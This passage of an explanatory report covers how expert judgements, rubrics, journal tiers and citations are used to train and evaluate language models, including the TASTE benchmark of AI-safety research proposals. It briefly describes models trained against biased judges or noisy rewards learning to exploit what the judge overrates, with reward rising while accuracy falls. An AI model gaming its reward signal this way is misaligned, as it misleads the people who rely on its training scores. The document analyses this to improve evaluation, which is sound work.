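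Judging got worse when GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each section and a judge applied it. The machine-written section scored higher every time, because the criteria tended to penalise authors for things they had left out on purpose and to reward breadth and fluent prose. A model trained against such a judge would learn to produce more of the breadth and fluent prose that the judge already overrates.

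Meta addresses this problem by treating the experts' writing as the gold label and adjusting the rubric until it favors that writing. A model drafts criteria, and the researchers check whether the experts' passages outscore machine-written ones. If not, they revise the instructions for writing criteria and try again. In an early trial on 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts' passages began 4.2 points behind on the papers held back for testing. They moved ahead in the fourth round of revision and led by 2.76 points after the seventh. The researchers then used the new rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B as a writing model, and repeated the process to find weaknesses in the improved model.

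On the least favourable of three such rubrics, the trained model's paper sections scored 9.60 on a scale where human writing counts as 10. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far behind GPT-5.6's 7.9. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced: "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)" ("slop" means bland, machine-made text).

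The human evidence for this is 38 blind judgments. In 18 of them, researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, readers of stories preferred the trained model 19 times. Results this lopsided are very unlikely to be luck, so the training probably improved the model's writing. But all 38 judgments compared the trained model with its untrained version, which often tried to fit a whole paper into the introduction. None compared a machine-written section with the expert's original, so Meta had to assume that the originals were better. Some may not have been, since good scientists sometimes write bad abstracts. The estimated size of the judges' bias depends on that assumption. Even so, the 100% result is hard to explain without a bias, because the machine would have had to write the better section every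 time.

### Who writes the criteria, and for how much

Specialist companies recruit the people who write and apply rubrics. One of them, Mercor, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Angelo (2026), *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. It advertised hourly pay from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and said the average was $86. Contractors grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says the real opportunity is teaching models "judgment, nuance, and taste".

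If the criteria for each conversation took an hour to write, at $86 an hour, criteria for 5,000 conversations would cost about $430,000. This is well below the $1.4 million estimated earlier for fact-checking 16,000 answers by hand, and the criteria can be reused in later training runs. Some specialists cost much more. On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in the United States ranged from $24 an hour at one company to $300 at another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Seniority may explain some of that range.

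Many of these workers don't have enough other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Journalists are in demand because they can write and check facts. For *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025), Nieman Lab interviewed several who worked for $17 to $35 an hour through Outlier, a platform that Scale AI owns. Eliza Partika, a freelance reporter in California, rated chatbot answers against a rubric, mostly in half-hour blocks. When the answer was a cover letter, she checked that it had the right tone and used the experience the job description asked for. She looked up any scientific facts. Others compared the work to spot-checking a story, verifying the names and figures but not every statement.

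Their opinions of the job vary. Cory Clark, a Philadelphia reporter and photojournalist who had stopped seeking freelance assignments, called it "really well-suited for journalists", though he sometimes struggled to find projects. Celia Hack, a radio reporter in Kansas, turned down a recruiter and wrote that the company was offering to pay her to make her own job obsolete. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes interviews with four more. Khaleda Khan, who spent six months correcting xAI's Grok, found that her reporting skills carried over well and described the job as "being an editor of a robot". Darius Osborne, who labels AI-generated videos for Meta, said he wasn't using journalism skills at all. Both earned more than they had in journalism, while the other two usually earned less.

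One of those two, Bettina Blass, came closest to writing a rubric. She spent a year and a half writing rules for a German tool that turns press releases into news articles. Journalists know without being told that the most important facts go first, but she had to spell this out for the tool.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric covers only what its author thought to include. An answer to the bicarbonate question could meet all the criteria and also warn of a drug interaction that doesn't exist, without losing any points. Criteria that list what an answer should avoid are meant to catch such errors, but the author has to anticipate each error. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing these criteria from their machine-written rubrics made no difference to the trained model's score. They suspect that predicting a model's most serious mistakes takes human intuition and expertise.

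The usual reply is that an incomplete list is still better than a single overall preference, because a grader without a list may overlook the same things and many others. The HealthBench results support this. Rubrics did better than overall marks, and longer rubrics did better than ones reduced to the essentials (37.2% against 34.9%). Rubrics also helped weak judges most, probably because each item requires a smaller decision. The choice of weights hardly mattered, as a rubric without them scored 38.8%. The arbitrary points that GAPS criticises may therefore do less harm in training than they could in the bicarbonate example.

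Specific criteria also give more consistent results. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), actors played patients in consultations with doctors and two AI systems. Different actors played ten of the cases a second time, and the researchers compared the two sets of rankings. Total scores from case-specific rubrics reached 0.915 on a scale where 1 means the same order both times, while broad ratings of general skills varied more. The comparison covered only ten cases, and a consistent ranking can still be wrong.

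Meta's study counts against this reply, because its rubric did worse than an overall preference. The difference in task probably explains this. A medical answer often fails because it omits a warning or gets a dose wrong, and an expert can list such requirements in advance. A good introduction depends much more on what the author leaves out, and most checklists reward including more. Rubrics should therefore suit medical advice better than essays, and work best alongside a check on length and relevance.

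Developers can also revise a rubric after seeing what it missed. *Into the Unknown* (2026) includes a test that can find such gaps. Its rubrics for AI-written research papers existed before any scientist had read the papers. Scientists then read three AI-written follow-ups to their own work, without knowing which model had produced each, and the researchers compared the scientists' criticisms with the automatic grades. A criticism that matches no rubric item could become a new item if the scientist can put it into words, which experts can't always do.

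## Learning from experts' past choices: an investment firm and academic journals

People often know more than they can explain. Most of us can recognise a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to do the same. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Tacit knowledge limits what a rubric can achieve, because experts can write down only the criteria they are aware of using.

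A model might learn such skill from examples instead of instructions. The economist David Autor argued in 2015 that machine learning would eventually overcome the problem this way, as Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) recount in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. Experts can supply the examples without explaining their choices. An investor can sort documents as usual, and a journal's editors have already chosen which papers to publish. Models trained on each kind of choice have outperformed models given good instructions, though it's less clear what the trained models learned.

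### Sorting documents at Bridgewater

Bridgewater is an American investment firm whose analysts receive far more news, research and email than they can read. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026) describes how researchers at the firm trained a model to help sort this material. In three of the six tasks, the model judges whether a document is relevant, for example to a senior investor or to the future direction of interest rates. The other three mostly involve finding where the useful text in a report or email ends and the boilerplate begins. The investors' answers served as the gold labels.

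The investors found these tasks trivial but struggled to explain their decisions. They marked an article about President Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant, and one about US shares falling after he threatened China with tariffs as relevant. Both articles mix geopolitics with finance, so a rule about subject matter wouldn't separate them.

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right about half the time when the prompt only stated each task. The experts then wrote fuller instructions and reframed some of the tasks. For example, they replaced a yes-or-no question with three labels: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. They did this because a small company's first sale of shares, for example, is clearly financial news but too minor to interest an investor who follows whole economies. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic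 methods for improving prompts did not raise accuracy further.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-235B, an open model, using reinforcement learning on labelled documents:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading models, task simply stated | about 50% |
| Best leading model, expert-written prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen, untrained | 44.8% |
| Qwen, standard reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen, improved reinforcement learning | 84.7% |

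The final model had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 21.8% for the best prompted model, a reduction of 29.8%. It also cost about a fourteenth as much to run. The investors had wanted at least 80% accuracy before trusting a system in their daily work, and they found the final model good enough, although it still gets roughly one document in seven wrong.

The result depended on the training method as well as good labels. Standard training left Qwen below the best prompted model. The researchers made three main changes: they trained on the tasks in rotation instead of mixing them, limited how strongly individual examples could alter the model, and penalised it for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72% and 75%.

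The experiment is also weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it first seems. Better instructions raised the leading models' accuracy by about 25 points, while the trained model beat the best of them by only 6.5. Once the investors noticed that relevant articles aren't always interesting, they could evidently put much of their skill into words.

Both companies benefit from a favourable result. Thinking Machines offers Tinker, the training service the researchers used. Bridgewater's version of *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* presents the project as part of an effort to build an artificial investor, and includes a notice that the people who prepared it are paid partly on the basis of the firm's revenues. The leading models in the comparison date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Thinking Machines reports that GPT-5.4 was only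 marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, but two such close versions are weak evidence of a trend.

An answer counts as "correct" here if it matches what Bridgewater's investors chose. The published results don't include how often two investors would choose the same documents, or whether reading those documents led to better investments. If two investors agreed on 85% of documents, the model would already match their choices about as often as they match each other's.

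Recording experts as they work might capture more than asking them for instructions. For *Hedge-Bench*, Cho, Huang and colleagues (2026) connected pairs of hedge fund analysts by phone to discuss a company both knew. They turned the transcripts into rubrics listing the points the analysts had made, such as that Iridium's satellite signals still work through storms and dense foliage. Eight models attempted 102 tasks graded with these rubrics, and the best got a perfect score in fewer than 16% of attempts. A perfect score requires covering every theme in the rubric, and a sound argument that the two analysts never mentioned gets no credit. Several of the researchers work for Trata, the company that records and licenses the conversations.

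### Finding the wrong labels

Bridgewater had first bought labels from outside companies whose labellers weren't investment experts. Models trained on them did poorly, and when the researchers read the models' reasoning, they realised that many of the labels were wrong. Having investors recheck every document would have been expensive, so they used a model to decide which ones to recheck:

1. They trained a model on the bought labels.
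2. They asked it to label the same documents again.
3. Wherever its answer differed from the bought label, they sent the document to an expert, who decided the label.

When a model can't reproduce a label it has just been trained on, the example is probably hard or mislabelled, and either way it is worth an expert's review. This only works if training stops early enough, because a model that has memorised every label will reproduce the wrong ones too.

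It also depends on the kind of mistake. Thinking Machines doesn't report how many labels were wrong, so take an imaginary set of 1,000 documents with 200 wrong labels. Of these, 150 are careless slips, and 50 come from a shared misunderstanding, such as marking every small share sale as interesting. The model will disagree with most of the slips, since they follow no pattern. But it will learn the misunderstanding, because that does follow a pattern. The table shows what happens if it disagrees with 80% of the slips, 10% of the misunderstandings and 10% of the correct labels:

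| Bought label | Documents | Sent to an expert | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| Careless slip | 150 | 120 | 30 |
| Shared misunderstanding | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 205 | 75 |

The experts cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to 7.5% by checking only about a fifth of the documents. But most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. Also sending the experts a small random sample of the undisputed documents would help to reveal them.

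### How much harm wrong labels do

Cleaning labels is worth the expense only if wrong labels do real damage, and researchers disagree about how much damage they do in reinforcement learning. One earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems scored within 5% of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had marked a right answer wrong because it was in an unfamiliar format.

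A fuller check, using GPT-5 Pro and some manual inspection, removed about 16% of the set. Training on the rest gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. Its average reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, so training would have looked successful to anyone watching only the reward.

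Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes made by people. They used BIRD, a widely used dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them. They found errors in 372 of a sample of 600 examples and corrected them. Across five models, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original sample than after training on the corrected one. Bridgewater sponsored the work, and Daniel Kang, who also co-wrote the document-sorting study, is affiliated with both the firm and the University of Illinois.

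The title of Bridgewater's plain-language summary, *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), overstates the effect of small numbers of errors on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Zhu and Kang's own experiments, making 10% of the labels wrong reduced performance by only about 1.5%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found something similar in programming in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. With up to 20% of rewards wrong, a small Qwen model stayed within 1 percentage point of its normal result, and with 30% wrong it stayed within about 2, though the margins of error allow larger losses.

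With more errors than that, the outcome depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models coped with up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but got worse with 50% on graph problems, as did a Llama model.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a simple way to predict whether a flawed reward will still teach a model anything:

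J = share of right answers that earn the reward − share of wrong answers that earn it

If J is above zero, errors mostly slow the training down. If it is zero or below, more training won't help and may make the model worse. For a yes-or-no label that is wrong with probability w, the right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − w and the wrong answer earns it with probability w, so:

J = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w

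With 20% wrong labels, J averages 0.6 over all the examples, which is well above zero, but it can be much lower for one kind of document. If labellers misjudge 90% of small share sales, J for those documents is −0.8, and training will teach the model to get them wrong however clean the other labels are. Human misunderstandings often concentrate errors in this way, unlike the random errors in Plesner and colleagues' main experiments. They also cause the errors that Bridgewater's cleaning method is most likely to miss.

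### Predicting a journal's rank from an idea

Academic journals have recorded their editors' choices for decades. Gong and colleagues, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used this record to train models to judge research ideas in eight social sciences. In each field, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model then condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results, the authors and the journal. The researchers labelled each pitch with the tier of the journal that had published the article. One pitch was for a study testing whether listing video-gaming skills on a CV affects an applicant's chances.

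The researchers fine-tuned small models on between about 2,100 and 5,600 pitches per field, with the tier as a one-word answer. Training three models in each of the eight fields cost about $80 in fees and 72 hours of processor time. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier, so guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Field | Best trained model | Best untrained model |
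|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

The untrained models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The trained models' confidence was also a useful guide to whether their predictions were correct. Among the tenth of predictions with the highest confidence, 94.6% were correct on average. The researchers therefore suggest using the trained models for the clearest cases and leaving the rest to human reviewers.

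In management, 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated the same pitches. Individually they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, well below the best model's 59.2%. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well as the editors, with a majority vote that was right 40.8% of the time.

### How a model can learn from reviewers who disagree

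Peer reviewers barely agree with one another. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 earlier studies that found an average kappa of 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The editors in their own study had a kappa of 0.047. It seems odd that a model could learn anything consistent from the decisions of people who agree so little.

A simplified example shows how it can. Suppose half of all papers are good, and each reviewer independently approves 70% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones. Two reviewers will give the same verdict on a paper with probability:

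0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Chance would give 0.5, so kappa is (0.58 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.16, almost exactly the figure from the earlier studies. But across 1,000 good papers and 1,000 weak ones, a single reviewer per paper would approve about 700 of the good and 300 of the weak. A model trained on these 2,000 decisions can learn what the approved papers have in common. If it learns to recognise good papers perfectly, it will match a reviewer's verdict 70% of the time, while another reviewer would match it only 58% of the time. Journals also usually consult several reviewers, and a majority of three would be right about 78% of the time.

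This works only when reviewers' errors are independent. If most reviewers in a field like a fashionable theory or distrust an unfamiliar method, the record will show that preference as clearly as their good judgement, and a model can't separate the two. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit a known bias towards cautious work and dominant schools of thought.

Standards also change. When the researchers trained a management model on articles from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy on the recent pitches was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It classified about 50% more ideas as exceptional than it should have, and the researchers attribute this to growing competition for space in top journals. The older training set was also about a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

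### What it means to beat the editors

The comparison with the editors is less impressive than it sounds, because the models had trained to predict a journal's tier, while the survey asked the editors to rate the quality of an idea. An editor who gave a low rating to an idea from a top journal because it seemed dull would count as wrong, even if most of the field later agreed.

A journal's tier is only a proxy for the quality of an idea. Good ideas end up in minor journals when the study is badly done, and the pitches didn't include results. Gong and colleagues accept that even a perfect judge of ideas would often disagree with the tiers. The editors' majority vote was also based on about three ratings per pitch, and covered only the 89 of 120 pitches without a tied vote.

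Some of the trained models' advantage probably comes from having learned where the boundaries between tiers lie. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven untrained models in the main management test never used the lowest tier. When the researchers showed models two pitches and asked which came from the higher tier, a trained GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% without training and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Guessing would give 50%, so the untrained models already ranked pitches fairly well, and training added much less than in the four-tier test.

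The editors may have had the same difficulty with boundaries. Their agreement rose from 0.047 to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They never tried the paired version, so nobody knows whether the trained model would have done better than they would.

A model could also place many of these pitches correctly by learning which subjects and types of article appear in each tier, without assessing the idea. In psychology, where accuracy was highest, the lowest tier includes journals devoted to religion, infancy and the Pacific Rim, while two of the four journals in the highest tier mainly publish reviews of existing research. The lowest tier in sociology includes two tourism journals.

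Gong and colleagues reply that if such surface clues were enough, untrained models would do better than chance. But an untrained model has no information about which subjects belong to which tier in this list, and the training examples would supply it. Their transfer test supports the worry. Models trained on management pitches scored only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, little better than the leading untrained models. A general sense of what makes a good idea should have carried over better. Topic probably doesn't explain everything, however, since several management journals in different tiers cover much the same subjects.

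### Citations as labels

Citations provide far more labels than journal tiers, and they reflect how other researchers used a paper after it appeared. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs from papers posted online up to 2024. Each pair came from the same field and about the same time, and the researchers labelled the paper with many more citations as better. They trained models to read the two titles and abstracts, reason in writing and choose one paper. In testing, they showed the model each pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it chose the more-cited paper both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

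Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model did equally well on papers from 2025, which appeared after the training data ended. Training also raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5% at predicting which of two submissions to a major machine-learning conference had received better review scores. To check that the models weren't just recognising famous authors or popular subjects, the researchers tested pairs of papers linked to the same academic and pairs on closely related topics. Training still helped on these pairs, but only by 8 to 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for Qwen3-30B and 19 for the smaller Qwen3-4B in the main test.

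Tong and colleagues succeeded with much the same method that had failed in the journal study. When Gong and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning on the management pitches, it reached only 40.3%, far below plain fine-tuning. They saw this as a sign that taste is hard to reason out in words. Given the later success, the failure may have more to do with their particular set-up or their much smaller dataset.

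Tong and colleagues then used a small judge trained on citations as a reward model, to teach another model to propose research ideas. Three leading models compared the trained model's ideas with those of its untrained version, and chose the trained model's 81.5% of the time. But when the researchers used the same small judge without citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

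Citations are a different proxy from journal tiers and have different faults. They build up over years and depend partly on how famous the authors and the journal are. Work that many others can use also gets more of them. In one example, the trained model correctly predicted that a paper on a general training algorithm would receive more citations than one on a method for generating training data, on the grounds that such algorithms stay useful for longer. That is a sensible way to predict popularity, but it would rank a brilliant answer to a question that interests only 50 people below the same algorithm paper.

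*TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025), a much smaller test, gave a more pessimistic result. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they had gained citations in their first 15 months. It also showed models pairs of summaries and built a second ranking from the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the citation ranking poorly, even when told that only citation speed mattered.

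The two results are compatible. Tong and colleagues picked pairs with a large gap in citations, while all 38 papers in *TastyBench* concerned one narrow subject and had at least 20 citations, so many were probably closely matched. The *TastyBench* researchers call their measure flawed because it may partly reflect well-known authors or access to computing power. They also had no human results for comparison, so the models may have failed at something people can't do either.

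Tiers and citations both record what a field rewarded, which may not match any one researcher's taste. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals. Some disagreed about the same pair, particularly when each proposal was better on a different criterion. For example, one researcher may value a new concept while another wants a method that applies widely. If each pair had a single label, one of these preferences would be marked wrong.

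Asking experts directly avoids that problem but produces far fewer labels. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), for example, has 92 pairs of proposals. Fan and colleagues combine the two sources. Their system first learns the field's general taste from later evidence such as citations and reviews, then adjusts it to an individual using only 15 of that person's choices.

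## Rating research proposals and philosophical arguments

Journal tiers and citations exist only for finished research. Proposals and ethical arguments have no such record, so anyone who wants labels for them has to ask people to judge them. AI safety research involves a lot of work like this, including the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to find out whether models can tell a good safety proposal from a weak one. It has only 92 pairs of proposals, and labelling them took ten researchers about 90 hours.

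### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the proposals. They started with 93 project ideas from a research fellowship at Anthropic and had the model work out what question might have prompted each one. They settled on 45 questions, some of which they wrote themselves. The model then wrote many proposals for each question, and a selection process kept three. Each proposal is less than a page long and describes a problem, some research questions and a plan.

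The ten researchers had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them worked on each question:

1. Each researcher reads the three proposals alone and gives each an overall score, from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also state their confidence as weak, medium or strong. This takes about 18 minutes.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair spends about 12 minutes discussing where their scores differ.
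3. Each researcher revises their own scores. The two partners don't have to agree.
4. Baig and colleagues look for two proposals, from the same question or different ones, that a single researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. That researcher's preference becomes the gold label.
5. They allow each proposal in at most ten pairs, because one of them would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166.

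The first three steps take each researcher half an hour per question:

45 questions × 4 researchers × 0.5 hours = 90 hours

That is about an hour for each pair kept. At $86 an hour, the average rate Mercor advertises, each pair would cost about $84, almost the same as checking one answer claim by claim in JSFactCheckBench. Each researcher spent only ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

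### What raised the agreement

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion pair, who hadn't heard the conversation. This is a sensible precaution, since two people who have just talked something over may agree out of politeness. For proposals answering the same question, the agreement rates were:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
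|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All labels | 53% | 49% |

Coin flips would agree 50% of the time, so experienced researchers working alone did hardly better than chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for labels that a researcher still felt strongly about after talking to a partner. Discussion may have taught people which of their opinions to trust without bringing those opinions much closer together. It did more than pool two people's scores, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement.

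The rise from 53% to 68% is less certain than it looks. The 68% comes from about 60 comparisons, and discussion could explain only the part of the rise from 59% to 68%, which could easily be luck. All seven researchers who gave labels after discussion did better on those labels than on their solo ones, but the researcher who supplied about half of those labels improved only from 59% to 62%.

Requiring a two-point gap between the scores made a larger difference. Among the confident labels, it raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question (on fewer than 20 comparisons) and from 64% to 79% for proposals answering different ones.

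Agreement on the final 92 pairs was hard to estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore took one outside researcher's score for each proposal, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. The proposal with the higher score matched the gold label in 77% of the 85 pairs that weren't ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they put agreement at 83%. But four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement is about 70%. If chance agreement is 50%, 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, which is below the usual threshold of 0.67.

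### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model classify 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
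| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

By talking, two researchers can correct a misreading, or one can tell the other about a paper they missed. Together with confusing text, these causes account for about a third of the disagreements. Different expectations and different weights account for 44%, and talking may only make those disagreements clearer. For instance, one researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, while their partner thought it unoriginal. Both kept their rankings after explaining their reasons.

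### What the filter removes

After discussion, the researchers' preferences about proposals for the same question gave 353 comparisons. Only 65 of these involved a strongly confident label, and 19 (about 5% of the 353) also had a two-point gap.

The filter uses one researcher's confidence and scores, regardless of whether anyone else agrees. It therefore doesn't directly remove pairs that researchers disagree about, and on 16 of the final pairs most outside opinions still go against the gold label. But it removes nearly all the close calls, so most of the remaining pairs contain one proposal the researcher thought good and one they thought poor. Someone who runs a research programme needs more help choosing between two decent proposals, and a model could get every TASTE pair right without being able to help with that.

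There is a good reason to filter anyway. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies that a is about 0.62, and 77% implies about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match only about 62% of the unfiltered labels, which makes it very hard to tell good models from bad ones.

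Baig and colleagues ran into this problem in a separate comparison, without discussion or confidence ratings, of machine-written and human-written proposals. Researchers preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time. The even split could just as well be noise as a sign that the proposals were equally good.

### How models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would typically have scored about 60%.

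Fable 5 probably wasn't just guessing, because its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and rose by as much when it scored proposals one at a time. But none of the nine newer models in the test did better. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, both released in July 2026, scored near chance.

The models erred partly because they rewarded proposals for how well they answered the question, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. The wording of the task also affected accuracy. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its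 own.

The comparison with people is also a little unfair to the models, because the 77% is for researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

Models do much better when experiments can show whether their ideas work. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best human expert with roughly 2.3 times less computing (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed ways to reduce faults such as deception, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers on public benchmarks. Poor scores on TASTE may therefore mean that models are bad at choosing what to work on, or only that they don't share the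 tastes of a few particular researchers.

### Why 92 pairs can test a model but hardly train one

A test only has to distinguish a model that guesses (50%) from one that judges as well as a researcher (77%). A set of 92 pairs is large enough for that, but too small to rank models that score 55% and 60%.

Training takes far more data. Gong and colleagues used thousands of pitches per field to teach models about journal tiers, and Tong and colleagues had 720,341 pairs of papers. At TASTE's rate, even the 65,000 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected would take experts about 64,000 hours, or 32 working years, and cost roughly $5.5 million.

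The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 independent pairs would. They involve only 50 proposals, and two researchers supplied 65 of the gold labels. A model fine-tuned on them could do well by learning those two people's habits. Similarly, when Baig and colleagues put researchers' scores and comments on other proposals into the prompt, models often reasoned about which techniques a given researcher seemed to like. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%.

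A pair is also useless for testing a model that was trained on it. Baig and colleagues recommend reserving TASTE to check whether other kinds of training have improved a model's judgement.

### Scoring the argument instead of the conclusion

In TASTE, researchers judge the whole proposal, so their verdicts depend on both their expectations and their priorities. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce disagreement in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* by giving people something narrower to judge. They focused on what they call conceptual questions, such as whether people have free will. Nobody can look up the answers to these questions, and there is no accepted method for finding them, but people can still make progress by arguing.

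Their central idea is that an argument is easier to assess than a conclusion, especially when it responds to a particular text. For example, philosophers have never settled whether utilitarianism is correct, that is, whether the right action is the one that does the most good overall. One objection is that utilitarianism conflicts with most people's intuitions about when it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Another is that it has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Supporters and opponents can agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to answer, and that the second hardly matters if the text was only about finite cases.

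The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts about ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. The texts come from books, blogs, students' coursework and elsewhere, and models wrote about half of the critiques. Labellers score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- centrality: how much the text's position depends on the claims under attack
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
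- correctness: how much of what it says is true
- clarity: whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning
- dead weight: how much of it adds nothing
- single issue: whether it sticks to one point
- overall quality

The overall score starts from centrality × strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either. The probability of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If X were false, that probability would drop to 0.5, a loss of one third, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17 of the position.

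People often agree on how much a critique damages an argument but rate its centrality and strength differently. One critique objects that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, still makes them think tactically. One labeller gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, so the labellers agreed almost exactly about the overall damage. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products.

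### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that a conclusion about what people ought to do never follows from premises that only describe how things are. One text in the dataset offers a mischievous counterexample, with names from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

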